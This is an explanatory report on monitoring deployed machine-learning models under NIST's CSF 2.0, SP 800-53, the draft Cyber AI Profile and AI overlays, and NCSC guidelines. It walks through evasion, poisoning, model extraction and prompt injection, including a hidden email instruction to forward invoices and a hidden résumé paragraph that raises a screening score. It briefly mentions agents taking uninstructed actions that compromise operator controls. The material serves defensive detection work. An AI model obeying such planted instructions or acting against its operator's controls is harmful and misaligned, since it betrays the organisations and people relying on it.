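# Monitoring and Anomaly Detection for Deployed Machine-Learning Systems under Cybersecurity Frameworks

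## Security detection and what a deployed model adds to it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from example data rather than following rules somebody wrote. Banks use such models to score card payments for fraud, email providers use them to filter spam, and many companies answer customers through chatbots that run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. Monitoring a deployed model means recording its inputs and outputs and searching those records for signs that somebody is attacking it or that it has stopped working properly. Anomaly detection is one way of searching them, by flagging events that differ from a learned or stated picture of normal activity.

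Monitoring deployed models for signs of attack grew out of the monitoring of networks, computers and users that security teams have done for several decades. Government agencies and standards bodies publish frameworks that set out what this monitoring should cover, and since 2023 some of them have begun to ask for the same monitoring of models. How well the older methods carry over depends a good deal on whether attacks on models leave traces that those methods can detect.

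### Outcome lists and control catalogues

A cybersecurity framework is a published structure that an organisation uses to decide what protection it needs, compare that with what it has, and explain the difference to managers, suppliers and auditors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes two widely used frameworks with different levels of detail.

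*The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (NIST, 2024) lists outcomes that an organisation may want to achieve, such as monitoring its networks for adverse events. Each organisation chooses how to achieve them, and NIST warns against treating the list as a checklist of actions because the right actions vary between organisations. NIST groups the outcomes under six Functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), which it divides into Categories and then Subcategories. Use of CSF 2.0 is voluntary unless a government makes it mandatory. An organisation can record which outcomes it achieves now and which it is aiming for in a document called a Profile. A Community Profile does the same for a whole sector or technology, and Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) have drafted one for AI, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*.

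The second document, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue of specific measures, called controls. Security staff usually call it SP 800-53. NIST wrote it for federal information systems, but other organisations may use it. Each control has a code, instructions for the organisation, a discussion, and often a set of optional enhancements. A detection control is meant to find an attack that is under way or has already happened, rather than prevent one.

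SP 800-53 is more specific than CSF 2.0 about what an organisation must do, but much of its text has blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under the control for reviewing logs, for example, the organisation specifies how often it will review them and what kinds of unusual activity it will look for, so it still decides what counts as suspicious. A control overlay fills in or adjusts these choices for one kind of system, and NIST is preparing overlays for AI.

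### The Detect Function and the controls beneath it

Under the Detect Function, an organisation finds and analyses possible attacks and compromises. The first Category, Continuous Monitoring (DE.CM), has five Subcategories, which cover monitoring of networks, the physical environment, personnel activity, services from outside providers, and hardware and software together with the data they handle. This monitoring produces what NIST calls "potentially adverse events". Under the other Category, Adverse Event Analysis (DE.AE), staff analyse these events, correlate information from several sources, estimate impact and scope, bring in outside intelligence about current threats, share their findings with the people and tools that need them, and declare an incident when an event meets the organisation's defined criteria.

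Detection depends on logs, but the outcome that covers generating them and making them available for monitoring (PR.PS-04) is under Protect rather than Detect. An organisation that neglects this outcome has nothing to analyse.

NIST states that the outcomes in its Cybersecurity Framework apply to AI systems as they do to cloud and mobile systems, but none of the eleven Detect outcomes mentions a model. The closest is DE.CM-09, which covers monitoring of hardware, software, runtime environments and their data. Readers have to infer that this includes a model and its inputs.

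SI-4, system monitoring, is the central detection control in SP 800-53. Its seven parts require the organisation to monitor the system for attacks, signs of possible attacks and unauthorised connections; identify unauthorised use; place monitoring devices where they will collect essential information; analyse detected events and anomalies; adjust the level of monitoring when risk changes; take legal advice on the monitoring; and supply the results to named people. Optional enhancements add near-real-time analysis, automatic alerts and periodic testing of the monitoring tools. NIST's examples of anomalies include large file transfers, long-lasting connections, unusual network ports and contact with suspect outside addresses, all of which concern the movement of traffic rather than the content of requests. The control has changed little since 2020. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity*,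 a page from the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, shows the May 2026 version of the catalogue, in which the first six parts of SI-4 have the same wording.

CA-7, "continuous monitoring", can be confused with the CSF Category of the same name, but it is mostly about the controls themselves. The organisation picks metrics, sets how often it will monitor them and how often it will assess whether its controls still work, then analyses the results, responds to them and reports. "Continuous" here means often enough to support decisions about risk, so a monthly check could qualify.

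The logging controls are AU-2 and AU-6. Under AU-2, an organisation chooses which types of event to log and explains why they will be adequate for investigating an incident afterwards. NIST's examples include password changes, failed logons, the use of administrator privileges and query parameters. NIST notes that an organisation may want to be able to log every file access but do so only in particular circumstances, because of the load on the system. Under AU-6, the organisation reviews the logs at set intervals for inappropriate or unusual activity and reports what it finds.

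### Signatures and anomalies

Nobody can read all of these logs. Even in the 1980s, people reviewing logs by hand could only sample or skim them, and researchers began to look for ways to automate the work. In 1980, James P. Anderson wrote in a technical report for a classified customer that audit records could help identify computer misuse, according to the timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on the early years of the field. In 1985, the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype, IDES, which was the first system to combine rule-based and statistical techniques.

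Signature detection developed from rules of the kind that IDES applied. The defender stores patterns from known attacks, such as a string of bytes from a particular virus, and the detector compares each new file or event with them. A match is strong evidence and easy to explain to an analyst, but somebody has to have seen the attack before. In its control on malicious code (SI-3), NIST says signatures may fail against polymorphic code, which changes its signature every time it replicates. As the alternative, NIST lists methods that examine the behaviour of code.

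The statistical side goes back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which appeared at a conference in 1986 and in a journal in 1987, and which later researchers treat as the founding paper. In her model, the system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour. It compares each new audit record with the matching profile, reports an anomaly if the record departs too far from it, and updates the profile when necessary. For example, if a clerk's profile shows about thirty customer files opened a day, always on weekdays, the system reports an anomaly when the same account opens four thousand files on a Sunday night. The system doesn't need to know the particular attack, the weakness it exploits or the type of computer.

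A profile can also describe a program. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded the requests that running programs make to the operating system, and reported that short sequences of these requests distinguished normal from abnormal operation well for several common UNIX programs. They built each profile of normal behaviour by exercising as many ordinary uses of the program as they could and by tracing it during real use.

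Anomaly detection can catch uncatalogued attacks, but it also raises alerts on harmless changes, such as a clerk's unusual activity before a deadline. It relies on the hypothesis that attacks look unusual. Because the system updates each user's profile as their behaviour changes, a patient intruder can shift behaviour gradually until malicious activity fits the profile.

### One alert, from log record to incident

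Suppose someone logs in to a manufacturer's payroll server at 02:14 with an accounts clerk's username and password, after eleven failed attempts. The server has recorded each attempt because the company chose to log failed logins under NIST control AU-2. Each record contains the six items listed in a related control, AU-3: event type, time, location, source, outcome and user identity. The server forwards the records to a security information and event management system, which gathers logs from many machines. The system raises an alert because one of its rules matches more than ten failed logins followed by a success. An anomaly detector also flags the login as unusual because the clerk has never logged in at night before.

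At this point the company has only a potentially adverse event. An analyst opens the alert and checks other sources (DE.AE-03). The source address is on a list, shared by other companies, of addresses used in recent attacks (DE.AE-07). The door-badge records put the clerk in the building on a night shift, at a desk with its own computer, while the login came from abroad. NIST suggests this comparison with physical access records in an enhancement to AU-6. The analyst estimates the scope from the server's log, which shows an export of bank details for six hundred employees (DE.AE-04). The company's criteria count any unauthorised export of personal data as an incident, so the analyst declares one (DE.AE-08). Under the Respond Function, staff then carry out the response plan, cut off the account and look for the root cause. If the clerk had been abroad and struggling with a forgotten password,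 the analyst would have closed the same alert as a false positive.

The failed passwords, the hour, the address and the export were each unusual for the server, so the analyst had plenty of evidence.

### Attacks that arrive as ordinary requests

A bank's fraud-scoring model can replace the payroll server in this example. Shops send the model the details of each payment, and it returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.8. A criminal with stolen card numbers has opened a shop account with the bank. When the bank blocks his first payment, he changes the amount, the time of day and the category of goods until the model returns a score of 0.74 and the payment goes through.

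The attacker logged in with his own valid credentials and used no malware that a signature could match. His requests had the right fields in the right format, the model ran as its developers built it, and the server recorded a success each time. If the bank logs only the six items from AU-3, its records of the final payment consist of a time, a caller and a successful outcome. The only evidence of the attack is in the payment details, the scores and the run of near-identical attempts.

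Input checks do not help much either. Under SI-10, information input validation, an organisation checks that inputs match its specifications. In NIST's example, a field accepts numbers from 1 to 100, so the system should refuse "387" or "abc". Every value in the criminal's payment is acceptable on its own, and the combination does damage only because of how this particular model responds to it.

The bank needs fuller telemetry to detect such an attack. For a model, this includes its inputs, outputs and scores, its version and settings, the identity of the caller, and any calls the model makes to other software tools. The general controls in SP 800-53 are broad enough to cover these records, because the organisation writes its own monitoring objectives under SI-4 and chooses its own event types under AU-2. But the controls give no guidance on what an attack on a model looks like, so an organisation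 can set its objectives and event types without considering one. Fuller records also increase privacy risk. NIST cautions that audit records may reveal personal information, especially when they include inputs, and the inputs to a chatbot are whatever its customers type.

The fraud case is an example of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model makes an error. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A change to an image can be too small for a person to notice and still cause a classifier to mislabel it.

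Poisoning happens earlier, in the model's training data. An operator might retrain a spam filter every week on messages that users have marked "not spam". A spammer opens several hundred accounts, sends his own messages to them and marks each one "not spam". Some weeks later, the filter lets his messages through to everyone. By then each decision looks routine, and the evidence is in old training data, where a cluster of accounts all marked one sender's messages "not spam".

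An attacker can try to copy a model through extraction, which means sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers. For example, if a company sells house valuations by the query, a rival with a paid account might submit two hundred thousand descriptions, spread evenly over every district and type of house. Any single query could have come from an estate agent, so the attack shows only in the account's history. If the rival divides the queries among fifty accounts, the attack is hard to detect even from each account's history.

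Prompt injection is specific to language models. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, intending them to override those of its operator or user. For example, an assistant that summarises a manager's email might process a message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The manager is authorised to use the assistant, the mail server accepted the message normally, and the assistant is allowed to forward mail.

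Older software is also open to injection attacks, in which an attacker slips a command into a field meant for data. An enhancement to NIST's SI-10 control suggests using an interface that keeps data separate from code, so that data cannot change the meaning of a command. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the text of the email as one sequence of words, and developers have no equally firm way to separate them. Defending a language model therefore relies more on detection than defending older software does.

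Signature detection and anomaly detection can both be applied to deployed models, but both have weaknesses. A list of phrases from known prompt injections is a set of signatures, which an attacker can evade by rewording the injection. Anomaly detection needs attacks to look unusual, but the criminal with the stolen cards was an adaptive attacker, one who knows of the detector and adjusts to it, and he was trying to make his payment look normal. Harmless inputs can also look very unusual. An honest customer who writes to a chatbot in a rare dialect produces an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike the data on which the model trained.

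### Security monitoring and performance monitoring

The team that built a model usually has its own reasons to collect telemetry: to track the model's accuracy, response time and running cost. The team is particularly concerned about drift, a change over time in the model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For example, a fraud model trained on last year's purchases may perform poorly after shopping habits change during a holiday season, even if nobody has attacked it.

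Performance monitoring of this sort measures whether the model still does its job, while security monitoring looks for attempts to subvert it. In a large organisation, the two may belong to different departments with different training and software, yet both use the same inputs, outputs and scores, and often detect the same symptom. For example, if the share of spam that a filter catches falls from 98 to 91 per cent, the cause could be new products with new vocabulary, or it could be evasion or poisoning, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which.

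Distinguishing drift from poisoning matters because they call for conflicting responses. The standard response to drift is to retrain on recent data. If the cause is poisoning, that data contains the attacker's examples, and retraining gives them more weight. A security team would want to preserve the data as evidence and revert to an earlier version of the model.

Under an enhancement to NIST's AU-6 control, an organisation analyses its audit records together with performance data. The enhancement's discussion mentions denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, and other unauthorised uses of resources, so "performance" appears to mean the load on the machines. The analysis could naturally include a model's accuracy as well, but the organisation would have to add that itself.

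### How to measure a detector

A detector sorts events into those it flags and those it lets pass, and it can be right or wrong about either. Suppose that researchers run one on 1,000 requests, of which they know 100 to be attacks, with this result:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless request | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. The detector raised 135 alerts and 90 of them were attacks, so its precision is about 67 per cent, and about one alert in three is a false alarm. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

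People confuse precision with the false-positive rate. If a third of a detector's alerts are false, its precision is two-thirds, but its false-positive rate may be 5 per cent or far lower.

Most detectors produce a score, and an operator sets the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. A lower threshold in the example might catch 97 of the attacks but also flag 180 harmless requests. The true-positive rate would rise to 97 per cent and the false-positive rate to 20 per cent, while precision would drop to about 35 per cent. A true-positive rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

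The definition of an event also matters. The natural unit is a message for prompt injection, but more likely an account over a month for extraction. A false-positive rate per message is not directly comparable to a rate per account.

The example assumed that somebody knew which requests were attacks. Researchers know this in an experiment because they planted the attacks. An organisation with a live system can estimate the detector's precision by having analysts judge each alert, but missed attacks produce no alerts to judge. It therefore cannot work out the detector's true-positive rate unless it learns of missed attacks in some other way, such as from a customer's complaint or a test attack of its own.

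## What NIST's drafts ask organisations to detect

NIST's general controls lack guidance on attacks against models. NIST is preparing two documents that should provide it: the Cyber AI Profile, which is based on CSF 2.0, and the AI overlays for SP 800-53. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework also contains outcomes on monitoring. Organisations can choose whether to use any of the three.

### Where the drafts stand

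Megas and colleagues released the Profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and warned that significant changes were possible. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The overlays are further behind. NIST first aimed to publish one for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it instead issued an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, with sample text for eleven controls, and postponed the full draft to between April and June (NIST, 2026). At the start of December 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing later than the outline. Overlays for generative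 AI and for AI agents, which act through software tools with limited supervision, are due after the predictive one, so NIST has published no overlay text on detecting prompt injection.

The term "super intelligence" in these page titles comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed the overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October but did not change documents it had already issued. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com article about NASA's response to the order, says the order kept the government's existing legal definition of AI. The new name should therefore not change which systems the drafts cover.

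### The Detect outcomes in the Cyber AI Profile

Megas and colleagues consider each CSF outcome under three Focus Areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems, Defend covers using AI in an organisation's own defences, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI. An organisation that wants to monitor a deployed model would look first at Secure.

Each outcome has a proposed priority in each Focus Area. Priority 1 (High) means that an organisation should usually address the outcome first, given its resources, and priority 2 (Moderate) means that it should come next. Priority 3 (Foundational) outcomes are generally important but may be less urgent, and Megas and colleagues caution against reading the label as "low". The ranking does not reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve. They describe it as subjective and expect organisations to adjust it.

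Where NIST found nothing particular to AI, it wrote that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". It defines this phrase quite strongly, to mean that the existing cybersecurity programme's activities are sufficient for AI systems. NIST treats the eleven Detect outcomes under Secure as follows.

| Outcome | Priority | What the draft adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| DE.CM-01, networks | 2 | Track, log and monitor AI traffic separately from other traffic |
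| DE.CM-02, physical environment | 3 | Standard practices apply |
| DE.CM-03, personnel activity | 2 | Monitor staff use of internal and external AI tools, including the sharing of sensitive data |
| DE.CM-06, outside providers | 1 | Nothing specific to AI, because monitoring methods stay the same |
| DE.CM-09, hardware, software and their data | 1 | Track actions taken by AI; possibly monitor inputs and outputs for adversarial inputs and anomalous behaviour |
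| DE.AE-02, analysis of events | 2 | Analyse events that affect AI systems, such as adversarial inputs |
| DE.AE-03, correlation | 3 | Standard practices apply |
| DE.AE-04, impact and scope | 3 | Standard practices apply |
| DE.AE-06, sharing of findings | 3 | Standard practices apply |
| DE.AE-07, threat intelligence | 3 | Standard practices apply |
| DE.AE-08, declaring incidents | 3 | Standard practices apply |

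Only four of the eleven entries contain advice specific to AI, and DE.CM-09 matters most for the attacks on models described earlier. Megas and colleagues give it priority 1 because an AI system can create data and write and run its own code, so an organisation needs new monitoring to follow what the system does. They say only that the model's inputs and outputs "may be monitored", so an organisation could probably claim to have followed this entry while keeping no record of what people send to its model.

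The entry for DE.CM-09 also ends with an ambiguous statement that standard practices apply to "human initiated AI activities". This may refer only to what an AI system does at an employee's request, which would make sense. But evasion, extraction and most prompt injection also start with a person, who sends a request or plants some text. A bank could therefore take the statement to mean that its existing monitoring is enough to catch a criminal who resubmits a payment until the fraud model accepts it.

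The most concrete warning signs are in the Defend column, where Megas and colleagues suggest watching AI systems for unexpected file writes, unexpected calls to other programs and newly generated executable files. Any of these could mean that somebody has manipulated the system or is using it to extract data. The advice is for AI that an organisation uses in its defences, but the same signs would be worth watching for in a customer-service agent. A company that uses no AI in its security team might skip the column and miss them.

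Separating AI traffic under DE.CM-01 is meant to show whether a person or an AI system started an event. This should help when an agent contacts a server it has no reason to contact. It would do little for the bank, because the fraud model receives the criminal's payments through the same connection as everyone else's. DE.CM-03 mostly concerns information leaving the organisation, as when an employee pastes a customer list into a public chatbot.

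The entry for outside providers, DE.CM-06, is harder to follow. Megas and colleagues give it priority 1 because many organisations rent their AI from someone else, and state that the methods of monitoring a provider remain the same. Yet the draft's general considerations for the same outcome recommend logging requests, responses, metadata and relevant metrics for third-party AI services, data that few companies collect from, say, a payroll provider. With a rented model, unlike rented storage, the customer's scores can also shift overnight because the provider has updated the model, even if nothing has changed on the customer's own systems. Without a version number in its records, the customer may mistake the update for drift or an attack.

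### What to log

All of this detection depends on records, and Megas and colleagues give the logging outcome, PR.PS-04, priority 1 in all three Focus Areas. Under the Secure Focus Area, they write that AI brings new metrics and parameters that an organisation needs to log for a complete picture. Their examples are detection thresholds and other inference-time parameters, the settings in use when a model produces an answer.

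Thresholds belong in the log because an investigator who has only a score can't tell whether the system worked as intended or somebody changed its threshold. For example, a spam filter might give a message a score of 0.85 and deliver it. The filter worked as intended if its threshold was 0.9 that day, but if the threshold should have been 0.8, somebody changed it, perhaps an intruder or an administrator responding to complaints about lost mail.

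However, the Secure entry omits the more basic records. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues write that logs should show the request, the response and whether the response complied with policy, and suggest protecting logs from tampering. An organisation must therefore compile its own list from several columns of the draft and add items such as the model version and the caller's identity. None of the entries for this outcome helps it decide how long to keep full inputs, which is difficult when they contain personal information.

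NIST's general guidance on logs does not currently fill this gap. According to NIST's *Log Management*, the agency was still working through comments in March 2026 on a revised log-planning guide, SP 800-92, which does not cover how to use log data. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may update or add to this guidance to cover model telemetry, model life-cycle events, the origins of data and models, and forensic evidence.

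### Whether standard practices are enough

The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" is reasonable for some outcomes, since a locked server room protects a model as well as it protects a database. It is more doubtful for correlating events and declaring incidents, where the procedure applies to models but the data and criteria it relies on may not.

Correlation normally joins records that share a username, address, machine or time. The rival who copied a house-valuation model by dividing his queries among fifty accounts left few such links, but the accounts' combined queries were unnaturally even. To find that pattern, the company has to compare inputs across accounts, which typical correlation rules aren't designed to do. The company could add such a comparison, and it would still count as correlation under DE.AE-03, but needing to add it would mean that the company's existing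 activities were not sufficient. Oddly, Megas and colleagues give correlation priority 1 under Defend, where AI does the correlating, and priority 3 under Secure.

NIST's own later work gives this objection some support. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the November publication of findings from a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the finding that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour. Correlating these sources helps an analyst little if none of them contains the attack. MeriTalk quotes the NIST report's warning that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. These are the judgements of workshop participants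 and NIST staff, not test results, and they concern incident response more than detection. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that existing activities are sufficient.

Declaring incidents (DE.AE-08) is difficult because an organisation's existing criteria may not cover attacks on machine-learning systems. The criteria might include unauthorised access, loss of personal data and an outage of more than an hour. A successful evasion attack can involve none of these if the attacker uses a valid account, takes no data and leaves the service running. An analyst could identify the attack correctly and still have no grounds for declaring an incident.

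Megas and colleagues seem to recognise this problem one step later, under the Respond Function. They recommend new criteria for triaging and validating AI-related incidents (RS.MA-02) and new categories for them (RS.MA-03), and they note that diagnosing attacks such as adversarial inputs may take new expertise, tools and methods (RS.AN-03). An organisation that followed the draft literally would write new rules for sorting AI incidents but keep its old rules for deciding whether one had occurred. CSF 2.0 leaves the incident criteria to each organisation, so one could argue that keeping them up to date is already standard practice. Even then, the draft could easily have included a sentence telling organisations to check their criteria.

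In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* separately defined an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The definition therefore doesn't help an organisation decide when an attack on its model has become an incident.

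Two other outcomes marked as standard deserve closer attention. Estimating scope (DE.AE-04) after a poisoning attack means finding every decision the affected version of the model made, which is possible only if the organisation logged the version with each decision. For threat intelligence (DE.AE-07), lists of hostile addresses rarely describe ways to fool a classifier. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues suggest that detection draw on research on adversarial machine learning and on reports from teams that test AI systems by attacking them. This advice would also fit under Secure.

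### The overlay outline for predictive AI

An overlay is closer to an engineer's instructions than the Profile. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, predictive AI analyses historical data to predict outcomes, trends or behaviour, for example in credit underwriting and the review of job applications.

In the January outline, NIST adds discussion to all eleven sample controls and fills in a blank for one of them (vulnerability scanning), but changes no instructions. NIST therefore explains how to interpret the existing controls for predictive models without adding obligations to the controls themselves. Three of the eleven controls are mainly about detection.

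The general version of **SI-4(2), automated tools for real-time analysis**, concerns near-real-time analysis of events on a system. In the tailored discussion, monitoring tools track interactions with all the data sets and algorithms used to train the model, and all activity associated with the deployed model. Automated methods identify attempts to subvert the model through poisoning or evasion. They also flag activity outside the "established parameters" for the model's responses, which may mean an attacker is trying to extract information. Alerts go to appropriate staff according to severity, with thresholds that the organisation sets.

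This is the fullest description of model monitoring in either draft and goes well beyond the Profile's statement that inputs and outputs may be monitored. But it assumes that automated methods can identify poisoning and evasion, and NIST names no method, no acceptable false-positive rate and no test that an organisation could use to check whether they do. Checking for departures from established parameters is anomaly detection, and the fraudster's final score of 0.74 would fall within those parameters.

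NIST extends **SC-5(3)**, the control on detecting and monitoring denial of service, beyond floods of traffic to cover data that corrupts the model's data, uncontrolled queries, and small changes to samples that worsen the model's performance. Activity outside known parameters and performance thresholds may indicate an attack and should lead to notifications and incident response. NIST is also concerned about self-inflicted denial of service, in which a model keeps updating itself in an uncontrolled loop.

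This entry usefully links performance to security. Under it, a fall in accuracy that a model team would normally treat as drift should also alert someone who considers whether an attacker caused it. But poisoning and evasion are oddly placed under denial of service, and a security engineer who read only the control's title might never think of them.

**SI-3(8), detection of unauthorised commands.** NIST extends this control to every access point of the model, during training and after deployment. Software that takes in data should check it for system-level commands, much as web applications check for injected database commands (SQL injection). NIST adds that even a command that could never run is worth detecting, because the attacker may use the system's response to refine the attack.

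This approach should work fairly well for predictive models, since database and operating-system commands have a recognisable form. It would not transfer easily to language models, whose instructions are ordinary prose.

NIST classifies systems by how much harm a security failure would cause. In the outline, it assumes that the AI system is in the "moderate impact" class and already has the standard set of controls for that class, called the moderate baseline. This baseline includes SI-4(2) but not SC-5(3) or SI-3(8), so for an organisation that meets the assumption, the overlay would extend one existing detection control and introduce two new ones. A small company that rents a model and has never adopted the baseline would have much to do before the tailored text became relevant. NIST invited comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

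NIST also lists nearly fifty further controls and enhancements for possible inclusion, but gives only their names. Several are important for detection: event logging (AU-2), log review (AU-6), continuous monitoring (CA-7), input validation (SI-10) and output filtering (SI-15), which means checking that a program's output matches the expected content. The missing text for AU-2 is probably the most serious gap, because SI-4(2) relies on automated analysis of everything that happens to the model, and no overlay entry yet specifies which records that analysis needs.

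### A mismatch in the attack identifiers

Each sample entry ends with one or more identifiers, such as NISTAML.031, from NIST AI 100-2e2025, the agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST builds the overlays by matching attacks in the taxonomy to controls, so an organisation worried about a particular attack could use its identifier to find the relevant controls.

SI-4(2) appears to lack identifiers for some of the attacks it discusses. Its discussion covers poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information, but its only identifier is NISTAML.031. NIST also uses that identifier, together with .03, .032, .033 and .034, for SC-7(10), a control on preventing exfiltration whose discussion covers extraction and attacks on the privacy of data and models. NISTAML.031 therefore appears to belong to a group of attacks that steal information, which would leave SI-4(2) with no identifier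 for poisoning or evasion. SC-5(3) also has only .031, which might fit its mention of uncontrolled queries but not its mentions of corrupted data and altered samples.

The outline is only a discussion draft, and NIST could easily correct this error. But if the error remained in the final version, an organisation searching for controls against evasion would miss the one entry that explicitly calls for detecting it.

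### Monitoring in the AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework covers trustworthiness in general, including fairness and reliability, so its monitoring outcomes are broader than detecting attacks. The three relevant outcomes are that an organisation monitors the functionality and behaviour of an AI system and its components in production (MEASURE 2.4), evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience (MEASURE 2.7), and carries out a plan for monitoring after deployment (MANAGE 4.1). The plan includes ways to collect input from users, let people appeal or override decisions, respond to incidents, recover and manage changes.

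Unlike any of the Detect outcomes in CSF 2.0, MEASURE 2.4 refers directly to the behaviour of an AI system, but a team could satisfy it by tracking accuracy alone. MEASURE 2.7 concerns security but calls for evaluation rather than constant monitoring. An organisation that wants to detect attacks would need to combine the two, so that security staff see what the model team measures.

MANAGE 4.1 adds customers' appeals, a source of evidence that the security controls lack. An appeal against a wrong decision may reveal an attack that the detector missed, but appeals give an incomplete picture because people who benefit from a wrong decision seldom complain about it.

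Megas and colleagues note that NIST is revising the framework under the White House's AI Action Plan, and they intend to include the revised framework in a later version of the Profile.

### NIST's résumé-screening case

Recruitment is one of the two uses NIST chose for the predictive overlay. A model scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. The organisation updates the model after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. The model can run on the organisation's own machines or at a cloud provider, and the résumés come from the public.

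NIST has not yet published a full set of controls for this case, but this example sketches how they might apply to a hypothetical insurer that receives 3,000 job applications a month. Its model gives each résumé a score between 0 and 1, recruiters see those above 0.7, and the company retrains the model every month on interview results. The thresholds in the table are invented, and a real company would have to set its own.

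| Control | Logged already | What the model adds | What triggers an alert | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Upload time, account, source address | Text the model received, score, model version, threshold | A score with no version or threshold recorded | Model team |
| AU-6, log review | Recruiters' logins and edits to hiring records | Which edited records will enter the training data | More than 20 interview results edited in a day | Security analyst, model team |
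| SI-4(2), real-time analysis | Network and server events | Similarity between résumés, and their scores over time | Ten accounts submit nearly the same text within two weeks | Security analyst |
| SC-5(3), denial of service | Traffic and server load | Interview success among selected candidates, number of retraining runs | Success falls from 45 to 30 per cent, or retraining repeats unexpectedly | Model team, security analyst |
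| SI-3(8), unauthorised commands | Malware scan results | Commands in the résumé's text or hidden fields | A database command in the document's title | Security analyst |
| SI-10, input validation | File type and size | Difference between the visible text and the text the model received | More than 50 words that a reader can't see | Recruiter, security analyst |
| SI-15, output filtering | Application errors | Form and range of each score | A missing score, or one outside 0 to 1 | Model team |
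| CA-7, continuous monitoring | Results of control assessments | Whether the new alerts still work | A planted test résumé raises no alert | Manager responsible for the system |

Suppose a man sells résumés and guarantees his clients an interview. He opens forty accounts with the insurer and submits versions of one résumé, changing a few phrases each time and noting which ones lead to an invitation. He eventually finds that adding a paragraph of insurance job titles, in type too small to see, raises the résumé's score from 0.52 to 0.74. He then adds the paragraph to his clients' résumés.

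The general controls would record forty successful uploads of valid, virus-free files. With the additions under SI-4(2), the company would receive an alert at the tenth similar résumé. An analyst would still have to investigate, because students using the same template from a university careers office could trigger the same alert. The students' résumés would share a layout and stock phrases but list different work histories, and their scores would not rise steadily. If the résumés came from the seller, the analyst would find the hidden paragraph by comparing what a reader sees with what the model received.

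She then has to decide whether this is an incident. The seller took no data and did not break into any system. Many honest applicants copy phrases from the job advertisement to get past a screening program, and few companies would treat that as an attack. The insurer might issue a warning for hidden text alone but declare an incident when coordinated accounts submit it. It needs to have a rule before the alert arrives, and the Profile's entry for DE.AE-08 would not have prompted it to write one.

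In a poisoning attack, by contrast, an intruder might use a recruiter's password to change 35 interview results from "unsuccessful" to "successful" the night before retraining. The hiring system already logs such edits, so the company only needs somebody to know that these records will train the next version of the model. The AU-6 alert goes to both the analyst and the model team so that they can stop the retraining, restore the original results and keep a copy of the altered data.

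If a cloud provider runs the model, the insurer can log the résumés it sends and the scores it receives, but it depends on the provider to identify the model version and to report any attack on the provider's systems. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop saw a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. This insurer's contract would have to require the provider to send a version number with every score and to give notice before changing the model.

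## What other frameworks and laws ask for

An insurer that follows NIST's drafts has to use a contract to get its model provider's help. Several other frameworks divide monitoring duties between the company that builds a model and the company that runs it, and the European Union has put some of these duties into law.

### The 2023 guidelines

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with the US agency CISA and partner agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines are voluntary and aimed mainly at providers, the organisations that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Two of the guidelines concern monitoring.

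In its guidance on monitoring behaviour, the NCSC asks providers to measure their models' outputs and performance so that they can see sudden or gradual changes that affect security. Providers should be able to identify both intrusions and natural drift. This combines security and performance monitoring, but the NCSC gives no method for telling drift from poisoning.

Under the second, on inputs, a provider logs the requests, queries or prompts its system receives, as far as privacy law allows, so that it can investigate misuse later. The NCSC adds that this "could include" explicit detection of out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs. That wording makes detection optional, but the NCSC doesn't hedge logging in the same way. Both are optional in the Cyber AI Profile, which NIST drafted two years later.

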